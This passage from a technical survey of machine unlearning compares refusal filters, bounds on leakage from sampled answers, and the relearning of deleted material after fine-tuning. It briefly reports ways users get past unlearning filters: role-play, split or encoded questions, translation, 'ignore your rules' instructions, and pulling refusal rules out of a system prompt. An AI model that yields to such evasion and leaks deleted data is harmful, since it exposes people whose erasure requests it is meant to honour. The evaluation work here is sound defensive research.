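With a fixed δ, a new request cannot lower the highest similarity, so CURaTE keeps refusing every question it has refused before. This rules out backward failure, in which new requests undo earlier deletions.

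### ICCU: written refusal rules

Pan and Wang store rules instead of individual requests. Their system, ICCU, clusters the embeddings of each forget set, and a language model writes a refusal rule for each cluster based on examples from it. One rule covers requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents". The developer keeps each rule and its cluster's average embedding, and discards the forget set.

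If a new question's embedding is further than a distance τ from every cluster, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model reads the three nearest rules and checks whether the question matches any of them. The developer can run this check in a separate call before the answer, or put the rules in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's question. With the system prompt, the model produces a verdict and an answer together, and the software replaces the answer with a refusal if the verdict is yes.

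ICCU wrongly refused 3.1% of MMLU questions with both checks, 5.0% with the distance check alone and 27.4% with the rules alone. Pan and Wang set the distance threshold τ so that at least 95% of each forget set lies within it, and they never lower it. One unusually varied forget set therefore widens the distance check for all the others.

Auditors can read the rules, which is an advantage over embeddings. But a rule that names Alice is also a record that she asked for deletion, and a user might get the model to repeat it from the system prompt.

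### Results over successive requests

The developers of the three systems used different tests and measures, so the rows of this table are not comparable with one another.

| System and test | Rounds | Deleted material, first round → last | Retained material, first round → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3, TOFU, accuracy | 5 | 13.0% → 17.0% | 85.7% → 85.2% |
| CURaTE, RETURN, overlap with correct answers | 10 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
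| ICCU, TOFU, share of questions refused | 20 | 97% → 93–100% | 2% → 5% |

O3 did less well at sorting messages by purpose. The original model was almost always right. With O3, accuracy on the deleted categories was 10.3% after the first round, but 50.5% after the second and 40.6% after the third.

RETURN contains questions about real people, and each person in the test asked for only half of the facts about them to be removed. On the retained facts, CURaTE's overlap in the last round was 0.58, slightly below the original model's 0.61. CURaTE caused no loss for people who had made no request, so its false alarms were mostly on questions about people who had.

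Pan and Wang report the full triangle of 210 scores described in the first section. No request's refusal rate changed by more than two points after its own round, even though the number of rules grew to 400.

### Misses and false alarms

If the base model can answer 90% of the deleted questions and the detector misses 7% of them, users get correct answers to about 0.07 × 90% = 6.3%. In general,

residual competence ≈ miss rate × the base model's competence.

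The detector in CURaTE missed about 7% of deleted questions on average across four benchmarks. The formula is approximate because the questions the detector misses may be easier or harder for the model than those it catches.

On multiple-choice tests, Pan and Wang replace each refused answer with a random guess, which is correct a quarter of the time on average. Qwen3-14B originally scored 79.6% on WMDP biology, and the separate filter missed 4.0% of the questions. If the model answers the missed questions at its original accuracy, the expected score is 0.04 × 79.6% + 0.96 × 25% = 27.2%. The measured score was 27.1%. By the same calculation, the filter could miss up to about 9% of the questions before the expected score exceeded 30%.

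False alarms add up over requests. Suppose each stored request has an independent 0.1% chance of blocking a harmless question. With 300 requests, the share of harmless questions blocked is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

Keeping that share below 1% would require each request to block no more than about one harmless question in 30,000 if false alarms didn't overlap, but in practice they do. ICCU refused 2% of harmless questions after one request and 5% after twenty. Twenty independent requests at the initial rate would have blocked 33%. The difference is probably because the same few questions lie close to many rules. A developer could also raise δ as the store grows, but then the model would again answer some questions about old deletions, and CURaTE would lose its protection against backward failure.

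The share of refusals that are justified is a poor guide to false alarms in actual use, where hardly anyone asks about deleted material. Suppose 100 of 100,000 questions are about deleted material. A detector that catches 93 of them and blocks 1% of the rest would block 999 harmless questions, and fewer than 9% of its refusals would be justified. A developer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

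A very large store can also increase misses. With a million embeddings, an exact search took 0.62 seconds per question. An approximate search took 0.12 seconds but found only about 79% of the ten closest entries.

The miss rate rises much further when users try to get around the block. With δ at 0.8, CURaTE caught 78% of deleted questions that asked the model to play a role, but only 41% of those that split the question into pieces. Lowering δ to 0.7 raised these figures to 96% and just over 65%, but also caused more false alarms. Questions encoded as strings of letters and digits mostly got through, because the embedding no longer reflected their meaning.

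ICCU refused at least 94% of the questions it was meant to block when users added a role-play instruction or told the model to ignore its rules. When questions were translated into Chinese, it still refused more than 90% of those it was meant to block, but it also refused around 30% of the harmless ones. A single average miss rate would hide these differences, so setting a ceiling on what remains requires separate tests for direct, reworded, translated and adversarial questions.

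### Other teams' tests of O3

In October 2026, Belieni and colleagues tested O3 on the model with three billion weights, using the same five-round series as for their own projection method.

| | TOFU | RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, original model | 0.667 | 0.497 |
| Utility after round 1 | 0.664 | 0.273 |
| Utility after round 5 | 0.639 | 0.062 |
| Exact memorization, original model | 0.99 | 0.66 |
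| Exact memorization after round 5 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Overlap, original model | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Overlap after round 5 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

On TOFU, O3 kept almost all of its utility but forgot little, and exact memorization never fell below 0.91. Belieni and colleagues attribute this to the detector, since the base model answers every question the detector misses. If misses were the only cause, the final overlap would suggest a miss rate of roughly 0.34/0.93, or 37%. Exact memorization would suggest a higher rate, but that test supplies the correct preceding words before each prediction. An adapter trained to open its reply with a refusal may have little effect in the middle of an answer, so 0.91 does not mean the detector missed nine questions in ten.

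On RWKU, O3 stopped giving the deleted answers but lost most of its utility, almost half of it in the first round. False alarms are a likely cause, because the retained questions also ask for short facts about famous people. Belieni and colleagues kept the detector settings from TOFU, and better settings might have helped.

Two other teams also found that O3 reduced utility. In Bae and colleagues' test on TOFU, overlap with the retained answers fell from 0.97 to 0.09 in three rounds. In their test on science questions, O3 kept its utility and blocked questions in their original wording, but often failed to block reworded versions. In Pan and Wang's test, O3 lowered the WMDP score to chance but also reduced Qwen3-14B's MMLU score from 74.7% to 61.9%.

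O3's results on TOFU alone thus range from almost no loss of utility to almost complete loss, which suggests that O3 depends heavily on the detector's setup. All three teams tested O3 as a rival to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully than its developers did. Belieni and colleagues did not test CURaTE or ICCU, so the figures above for those two come from the methods' own developers.

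### Is blocking a form of unlearning?

Bae and colleagues call their approach behavioural unlearning, which aims to stop users from receiving the flagged information, quickly and without losing other knowledge. They contrast it with parametric unlearning, which changes the weights. Gao and colleagues also argue that exact removal from the weights is often unnecessary. The most widely used models are available only as a service, so outsiders cannot tell which version a company runs, even if the company has unlearned something. Cryptographic proofs could show that every answer came from the approved system, and would work equally well for a changed model and for a frozen one with a detector.

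Pan and Wang add that methods that change the weights often only suppress knowledge too, as refusal training did in the first section.

Belieni and colleagues object that both O3 and CURaTE leave the information in the base weights. Anyone who has those weights can run them without the detector, and the model then performs exactly as it did before the first request. Qwen3-14B's score on WMDP biology would return from 27.1% to 79.6% without any attack or further training. The same would happen if a company built a second product on the base model and left out the filter. Pan and Wang count it as an advantage that a developer can revoke a deletion by removing its rules, but this also means that Alice's deletion lasts only as long as the developer keeps the rule.

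The right view depends on who has access to the weights. If a model is available only as a service, an upper bound on its outputs can be meaningful, provided it holds against users who try to get around the block. If the weights are public, residual competence is that of the original model, however good the detector is. Gao and colleagues also recommend O3 for open models, where it restrains only people who choose to run it.

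Blocking may work best as a temporary measure. The French data protection authority accepts filters until the next training run, and Bae and colleagues suggest that periodic retraining could handle requests once there are too many to store. A developer could block a topic on the day of the request, remove it from the weights in the next batch and then delete the stored embedding or rule. Deleting these entries would bring the false-alarm rate back down, much as retraining resets the error budget in certified removal. But the developer would have to test the new weights with the filter switched off, because a working filter would hide a failed deletion.

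## Bounding leakage from sampled answers, round after round

Researchers usually test an unlearned model by asking each forget question once and scoring the greedy answer, which the model builds by taking the most probable token at every step. Chatbots normally sample each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gives a deleted answer 5% of the time, the greedy test may never show it, but a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

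*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained with NPO to forget a set of news articles. When the model was asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, its greedy answer was unrelated text about debris, but one of 64 sampled answers began with the correct number, 669. Once sampling produces the first token of a deleted answer, the model assigns much higher probability to the tokens that follow, so even a small probability on the first token can leak the whole answer.

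### An upper bound from samples

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, showed how to turn sampled answers into a limit on leakage. Let p be the probability that a sampled answer to a fixed question leaks deleted material. The developer samples n answers and counts the leaks. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the largest p at which so few leaks would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If there are no leaks at all, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bound is

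p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 clean samples, this gives 0.30% at 95% confidence. One leak raises the bound to 0.47%, and three leaks raise it to 0.77%.

At a leak rate of 0.30%, a user who tries 200 times gets a leak with probability 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%. Reducing this to 1% would require a p of about 0.005%, and demonstrating that takes roughly 60,000 clean samples. It therefore makes sense to decide first how many attempts the model should withstand, and then derive the ceiling on p from that number.

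Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampling produced correct answers, and the upper bound on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A high bound can also result from too few samples, since even 28 answers without a leak only lower it to about 10%. They also sampled 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question. Some unlearning methods had greedy answers that overlapped equally with the correct answer, yet their sampled answers differed greatly in how close they came to it.

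For graded scores such as overlap, the probability that an answer scores above x is at most the observed share of such answers plus √(ln(1/α)/2n), where n is the number of sampled answers and α is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.05, the bound is at least 3.9%, even if no sampled answer scored above x. It holds for every x at once. A developer who fixes x in advance can count each answer above it as a leak and use the much tighter Clopper-Pearson bound.

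### What repeated attempts reveal

Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If each answer is scored only as leaking or not leaking, Leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers per question and compute the fraction of all possible k-answer groups that contain a leak. If two of the 200 answers leak, Leak@1 is 1%. A random group of 64 excludes both with probability (136 × 135)/(200 × 199), or 46%, so Leak@64 is 54%.

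The table shows their results for a model with one billion weights after the deletion of 20 TOFU authors. Another language model judged whether each sampled answer implied the correct one.

| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
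| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with less varied answers | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Scholten and colleagues proposed the remedy in the fifth row, which trains the model to answer forget questions in nearly the same way every time, so that sampling reveals little beyond the greedy answer. Here it leaked slightly more than plain NPO. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, samples answers during unlearning, adds the leaking answers to the forget set and trains again.

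The paper presents these figures as leakage, but the retrained reference reached 62.2% after 128 attempts, so much of it must be guessing or mistakes by the judge. A relative ceiling therefore has to use the same number of attempts for both models. At 128 attempts, NPO exceeded the reference by about 12 points. RULE was far below it, which is more forgetting than a relative ceiling requires, but RULE had also trained on the test questions.

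Absolute ceilings have a similar problem. A 30% ceiling makes sense only for a single attempt, because random guessing on a four-option question gives at least one right answer in eight attempts with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. On the WMDP biology questions, the model unlearned with NPO scored 26% however many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled. This flat score was a sign of damage, because the model wrote gibberish when given no options.

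Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many services use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With p at 0.2, Leak@k on TOFU hardly rose with the number of attempts, probably because a single token often has more than 20% of the probability. Without this restriction, Leak@k rose steeply. A developer should test with the loosest settings that users can choose, and if the weights are public, users can choose any settings.

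Leak@k is an estimate, not an upper bound. If none of the 200 answers to a question leaks, the estimate is zero for every k, but the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the chance that any one answer leaks is still 1.5%. At that rate, 128 attempts would produce at least one leak with probability 85%.

### Finding rarer leaks

Establishing very low ceilings takes far more samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful answers from models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

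To avoid drawing so many samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the real model was to give it compared with the altered one. If 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those, the estimated rate is 0.01%. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

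For unlearning, the model from before the deletion would be a natural choice for the altered version, because it still gives the deleted answers. Angell and colleagues did not test this. The result would be an estimate without a Clopper-Pearson guarantee, and it could miss forms of leakage that the older model rarely produces.

### Two hundred and ten tests

After each of 20 rounds, the developer has to test every forget set deleted so far, which makes 210 tests in total. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, about ten of the 210 could be wrong. For 95% confidence in all of them together, the developer can divide the 5% equally, so that each test may fail with probability 0.05/210. This works even if the results are related, as they will be when the same sets return in every round. With 1,000 clean samples per test, the bound becomes

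1 − (0.05/210)^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.83%.

At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in 200 attempts is 81% instead of 45%. Getting the bound back to 0.30% takes about 2,800 clean samples per test, so the whole series needs 585,000 answers instead of 210,000.

Developers who don't know how many rounds there will be can give round t a share of 0.05/(t(t + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 0.05. At round 20, they divide that round's share among 20 forget sets, and 1,000 clean samples give a bound of about 1.2%.

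These figures assume one test for each forget set, with a question drawn at random for every sample, so the bound applies to the leak rate averaged over the questions. If a set has 40 questions, an average of 0.30% is compatible with one question that leaks 12% of the time and 39 that never leak. Bounding all 40 separately would require 8,400 tests over the series. Dividing the allowed error among that many tests adds few samples to each one, and 1,000 clean samples would still give a bound of about 1.2% for each question. However, the developer would need 8.4 million answers in total.

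### Looking more than once

The Clopper-Pearson bound also assumes that the developer fixes the number of samples in advance. A developer who keeps sampling until the bound looks good enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence avoids this. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, such that with probability at least 95%, every interval contains the true value. The developer can therefore check the interval after every answer and stop at any time, for any reason.

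One way to construct such a sequence, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes in general form, is to treat each possible leak rate as the subject of a bet. For a candidate rate p, the tester divides the average probability of the observed results over all possible rates by their probability at p. If p is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1 and stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore rule out every p whose ratio has reached 20. With all rates weighted equally and no leaks in n samples, the ratio is 1/((n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ), and the bound is

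p ≤ 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n).

After 1,000 clean samples this is 0.99%, about three times the ordinary bound. Reaching 0.30% takes around 3,750 samples.

Researchers have applied the idea to deployed models. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) raises an alarm when the lower bound on a model's current error exceeds the upper bound on its original error by more than a set tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the monitoring lasts. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) checks models of loan risk every month and guarantees an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. For language models, *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers to a prompt until a confidence sequence shows that the rate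 of unacceptable answers is above or below a limit. Its intervals are much wider for rare events, with an upper limit of 5.5% after 1,000 clean samples, so the choice of confidence sequence matters a great deal.

In repeated unlearning, the leak rate can change with every release. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can also track a changing rate, but its guarantee then covers only the average so far. If ten releases never leak and the eleventh leaks 2% of the time, the average over equal numbers of samples from each is only 0.18%. The developer should therefore start a new sequence for every release and forget set and divide the 5% chance of error among them. With 210 sequences, 1,000 samples without a leak in one sequence give a bound of about 1.5% on its leak rate.

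### Slightly altered examples

All these bounds apply only to the prompts tested. Angell and colleagues reworded each harmful request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in seven million to one in 700.

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, found a similar weakness in image classifiers. They deleted half the training images of one class and then added small random changes to the deleted images. They define residual knowledge as

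(share of altered copies the unlearned model recognises) / (share the retrained model recognises).

If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model recognises 60, the ratio between them is 1.5. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the deleted images showed residual knowledge after changes too small for a person to notice.

Fine-tuning on retained data left the ratio well above 1. On a smaller dataset, one method came close to the retrained model's accuracy but still had a ratio above 1, so checking accuracy on the original images would have missed the problem. Gradient ascent removed too much, so its ratio was below 1 even on unaltered images. Hsu and colleagues' method, RURK, raises the loss on altered copies as well as on the originals. It kept the ratio near 1 for the smallest changes and lower for larger ones.

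The study lacks an important control, a comparison of retrained models with one another. Hsu and colleagues set the ratio for retraining to exactly 1, but two retrained models can differ. Suppose retraining is equally likely to produce a model that recognises 40% of the altered copies of an image or one that recognises 80%. The four equally likely pairings of two such models give ratios of 1, 1, 0.5 and 2, which average 1.125. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of remaining knowledge without this control, which Li and colleagues included for the robot arm.

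Hsu and colleagues' further argument, that certificates do not extend to altered inputs, needs qualifying. A certificate does limit the probability that the unlearned model recognises any given altered image, because checking for recognition is just another test of the model. But it does not guarantee that a particular unlearned model and a particular retrained one will agree on that image.

A developer can broaden the test of a language model by generating a new rewording for each sample. If 1,000 rewordings produce no leaks, the 0.30% bound applies to the average leak rate across the rewordings the generator would produce. An attacker would search for the worst rewording, which may leak more often than the bound allows.

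### A monitoring routine

*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate manager who can query the original and unlearned models and watches for both incomplete and excessive deletion. The manager scores each deleted example by how much the model's confidence in it has changed, compared with the change on data never used in training.

Their experiments show why previously deleted sets need retesting after each new deletion. They deleted five classes of CIFAR-10 images one after another and retested the first class, aeroplanes, each time. With several methods, the aeroplane score fell markedly after they deleted cars, which look somewhat like aeroplanes, and recovered as they deleted birds, cats and deer. Gradient ascent did very well on the first deletion, but its score dropped sharply after the second. A retrained model's scores stayed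 almost perfect throughout.

However, the score works poorly for scattered deletions. At a very low false-alarm rate, it detected almost all images of a class that retraining had removed, but only 13.7% of 500 randomly chosen images. It therefore cannot confirm most ordinary privacy deletions one by one. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025), a later version of the paper, uses a different score that needs one extra model for comparison and also works on language models.

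For a language model, the manager could sample answers from each candidate release before users see it. The test would include direct and reworded questions for every past forget set, plus known attacks, with any filter switched off. The manager would then compute lower and upper confidence bounds on leakage for each set.

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| All upper bounds are below the ceiling, and utility is above its minimum | Release the model |
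| The ceiling lies between the two bounds for some set | Sample more answers |
| The lower bound for the newest set is above the ceiling | Repeat the deletion from the last release with stronger settings |
| The lower bound for an earlier set is above the ceiling | Discard the update and repeat the round with protection for that set |
| Utility is too low, or the repeated round also fails | Retrain, or delete all the sets together from the original model |

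Before release, the developer has to show that leakage is low, so the decision depends on the upper bound. With Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm, the model is presumed acceptable until the lower bound shows otherwise. That suits a model already in use, where a false alarm could take a working service offline. The trigger here is measured leakage, whereas in certified removal a calculated error triggers retraining. The weight-based monitors for image classifiers could at most help choose which sets to test first.

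Rolling back a released model also undoes its most recent deletions. If round 8 brings back material from set 3, returning to the round 7 release removes that leak but restores everything round 8 deleted. The developer therefore needs a filter for set 8 until a new version passes. If the earlier release also failed for set 3, the filter needs to cover both sets.

The bound also depends on how many leaks the program that judges the answers misses. If it misses half, 1,000 apparently clean answers support a bound of 0.60% rather than 0.30%. The program should therefore be tested on answers known to leak, including partial and reworded ones.

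### Who keeps the test questions

The routine requires questions about old forget sets. In copyright cases, the rights holder still has the works, so questions can be written from them, but a developer with a duty to erase personal data may not be able to keep the questions.

One solution is to let the person who asked for deletion keep the test questions. Alice could submit her questions after each release, or ask an independent auditor to do so, and the auditor would tell the developer only whether the model passed. This also prevents the developer from training on the test. But few people will want to submit questions every month, and an auditor who stores them for thousands of people holds a very sensitive collection. Wang and colleagues warn that even the scores could reveal private information if outsiders obtained them, because the scores depend on who was in the training data.

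The developer could instead store a keyed fingerprint of each answer, a short code computed from the text with a secret key, and compare it with fingerprints of the model's outputs. This hides the answer from anyone without the key, but if the answer is a phone number, someone with the key can try every possible number until one matches. The developer would also still need a question to ask the model.

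Developers could also collect evidence before discarding the forget set. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) measure the average fall in the log-probability of a deleted answer's tokens from the original model to the unlearned one. If every token's probability falls from 80% to 10%, the score is ln 8, or about 2.1. They count a deletion as auditable if such scores clearly separate deleted data from retained data. Most of the eleven methods they tested passed, but gradient ascent without a retain loss did not. They also added a training step that aims for a score of at least 6. A developer could keep the score after erasing the text, as evidence that the deletion changed the model, but it would not show whether the change survived later rounds.

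Profiles of invented people are probably the best substitute for real people's data in continued testing. The developer adds the profiles to the data before the original training, then deletes a few in each round along with the data covered by real requests. Because the profiles describe no real person, nobody has a right to have them erased, and the test can keep asking about them for as long as the model is in use. If the developer deletes 60 of these profiles and none becomes recoverable, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of 4.9% on the share of similar deletions that fail.

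The test assumes that the invented people are similar to the real ones, and they may not be. An invented person may appear in a few short texts, while a real one may appear in thousands of documents and have relatives and colleagues whose data stays in the model. To make the comparison fairer, the developer could vary how often the invented people appear and connect some of them to others who are not deleted. Even then, the test measures how well the procedure works in general and cannot show that the model has forgotten Alice.

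## Forgotten material that returns after further training

A sampling test measures one set of weights, but few models keep the same weights for long. Anyone who downloads a public model can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune models online. In repeated unlearning, the developer also trains the model again in every round. Further training can bring back deleted material, which researchers call relearning. Recovery tests of this kind partly reversed FIT's forgetting, and image classifiers regained deleted classes in later rounds without any training on the old data. A model can therefore be within its ceiling at release and exceed it after a little ordinary fine-tuning.

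### Training on related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmless text on a related subject could bring back deleted knowledge. They removed WMDP's hazardous material from two language models, then fine-tuned the models on general public information. They checked that this text did not answer any of the test questions. A language model scored the fine-tuned models' written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

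| Method | Zephyr-7B, unlearned | Zephyr-7B, trained further | Llama-3-8B, unlearned | Llama-3-8B, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 1.38 | 3.47 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 1.06 | 3.43 |

Before unlearning, the models scored 5.92 and 3.69, so most of the lost ability came back. The same happened in a test that used only 15 passages from a Harry Potter book. Overlap with the original text was 0.84 before unlearning and 0.03 after NPO, but it rose to 0.72 when the model trained on general facts about the characters.

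In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on fragments that ended at "Anthony" and never mentioned "Mark". After 17 steps, the model always produced the pair if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. This suggests that unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the link between them in place. Training on gibberish brought the pair back in only 9% of cases, so it matters whether the new text is related to the forgotten material.

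### Training on retained data alone

When forgotten material returns in a language model, it is hard to tell how much the model had retained and how much it inferred from the new text. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the deleted pictures. They deleted 500 unusual aeroplane pictures from a model trained on CIFAR-10. After unlearning with any of several methods, the model classified around 50% of these pictures correctly, about the same as the retrained reference model. They then trained both models further on the remaining pictures alone. The unlearned model's accuracy on the deleted pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model's stayed at 50%.

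Neither model was trained on the deleted pictures at this stage, so the difference must come from information that unlearning had left in the weights. Typical aeroplane pictures would not have revealed it, because a model recognises them even if it was never trained on them.

Siddiqui and colleagues propose a relative standard for such tests. The unlearned model should score no higher on the forget set than the reference does after both receive the same further training. This matters for repeated unlearning because most updates include a retain loss, so each new round trains the model on retained data. Training on retained data brought the aeroplanes back, and it might also explain some of the backward failures that Shi and colleagues observed.

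Models resisted relearning better when their weights had moved further from the original, or when there was a barrier of high loss on the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods that push the weights away from the original, and these resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. This supports the FIT paper's argument that drift can be too small, although distance alone does not prove deletion. A developer who sets a tight limit on drift to protect utility may also make each deletion easier to reverse.

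### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. It is reversible if brief further training almost restores the original score on the forget set, and catastrophic if performance on retained data also collapses. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

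One study processed 100 deletion requests one after another on Yi-6B, using gradient ascent at three learning rates, and then briefly trained the model on all the deleted texts. The original model predicted 78.9% of the forget set and 65.5% of the retain set correctly.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Internal shift before relearning |
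|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 |

All three models looked ruined after unlearning, but two recovered completely. The return of forget accuracy is weak evidence that these models had kept the deleted texts, because the relearning data included those texts and a model that had never seen them might have learned them just as quickly. The recovery of retain accuracy is more informative because the relearning data contained none of the retained texts. Unlearning must therefore have suppressed the models' general ability to predict such texts without destroying it.

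A developer could use the last column as an early warning. For each layer, Xu and colleagues find the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most and measure how far the unlearned model's activations have shifted in that plane, then average the distance over the layers. The shift was more than ten times as large in the model that never recovered, although accuracy before relearning was close to zero in two of the three cases. They give no general threshold, because the values depend on the method and the task. In this experiment, the model with the large shift was also broken, so a large shift alone would be a poor sign of success.

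A version of gradient ascent that updates only selected weights came closest to the ideal. After 50 requests, forget accuracy was 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But retain accuracy had dropped by 14 points. The relearning data also contained no deleted texts, whereas in the main experiments, training on 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. "Irreversible" here means only that the material did not return after one kind and amount of training.

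### Why the order of earlier training matters

The history of a model before unlearning also affects what remains. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. They consider two linear models that trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Because the second stage partly overwrites the first, the models end with slightly different weights. If Δ₀ is that difference, then after t steps of gradient ascent on k forget examples X it is

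Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX

and η is the step size. As in the theorem about image classifiers, the part that lies along the forget examples grows exponentially, and so do the differences between the two models' predictions.

Suppose the same recipe is applied to two models with different histories, and their predictions start 0.2 apart and diverge by 10% per step. After 20 steps, the predictions are about 1.35 apart, so at least one must be 0.67 or more from any single reference.

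Letting the reference depend on the order would help only in short runs, even though retraining in a different order also gives a different model. The distance between the two references is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so at least one unlearned model must eventually move away from its own reference.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the effect appears within the few steps that developers would use. They trained five language models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: following instructions, the TOFU author profiles, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, then unlearned it with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. For two of the models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the stages.

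In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusal stage had come last. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but only by 2.9 if it had learned them last. A developer may therefore need more steps to remove data added shortly before a deletion request than to remove older data.

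Training order also affected how thoroughly the model forgot. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of the same answers, and Yu and colleagues unlearned only one. The other wording also became unlikely in two of six training orders but survived in the other four.

The theorem does not cover methods that use retained data, which include most of the methods in the earlier sections. But it weakens the case for choosing settings once and reusing them. In repeated unlearning, every deletion adds a stage to the model's history, and two copies of a model that receive the same requests in a different order may need different settings.

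### A bound for nearby weights

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose a way to bound how much forgotten ability lies close to the current weights. Let A(θ) be the score on the deleted material of a model with weights θ. The developer makes many copies of the model, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and measures A for each copy. The bound t is the score that a share q̄ of the copies do not exceed, where

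q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The theorem covers every shift v of length at most η in the weights. If the developer adds the same kind of noise to the shifted weights θ + v, the resulting model scores at most t with probability at least q.

For example, let q be one half and η equal to σ. Then Φ⁻¹(q) is 0 and q̄ is Φ(1), or 84%. Suppose the noisy copies have a median score of 12% on the forget set, and 84% of them score at most 20%. After any shift of length up to σ, the median score of noisy copies around the shifted weights is at most 20%, the 84th percentile before the shift. For a shift of 2σ, the bound is the 97.7th percentile, and for 3σ it is the 99.87th.

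The reason is that the noise around θ and the noise around θ + v form two bell curves whose centres are at most η/σ standard deviations apart. A set of weights that has probability q̄ under one curve must have probability at least q under the other. The proof comes from *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024), which limits how well classifiers can learn from a dataset, provided their weights lie in a particular region. (The theorem also gives a lower limit on the score, but that limit holds with probability 1 − q, not q as printed.)

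The theorem does not limit the score of the shifted model itself. Someone who fine-tunes a model uses the exact weights that training produces and has no reason to add noise to them. That model could score 100% on the deleted material even if almost every noisy copy of it fails.

A second theorem from Zhang and colleagues is meant to reduce testing. Certified unlearning is random, so each run gives different weights, and testing noisy copies of each result would take a lot of computation. The theorem transfers the bound from one tested model to another run with an (ε, δ) certificate. The transfer holds with probability at least e^(−ε)(P − δ), where P is the probability that a run ends within η of the tested weights. If P is 90%, ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, the transfer holds with probability at least about 55%. In a large network, though, the noise that a certificate requires spreads the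 runs so widely that P is practically zero unless η is very large.

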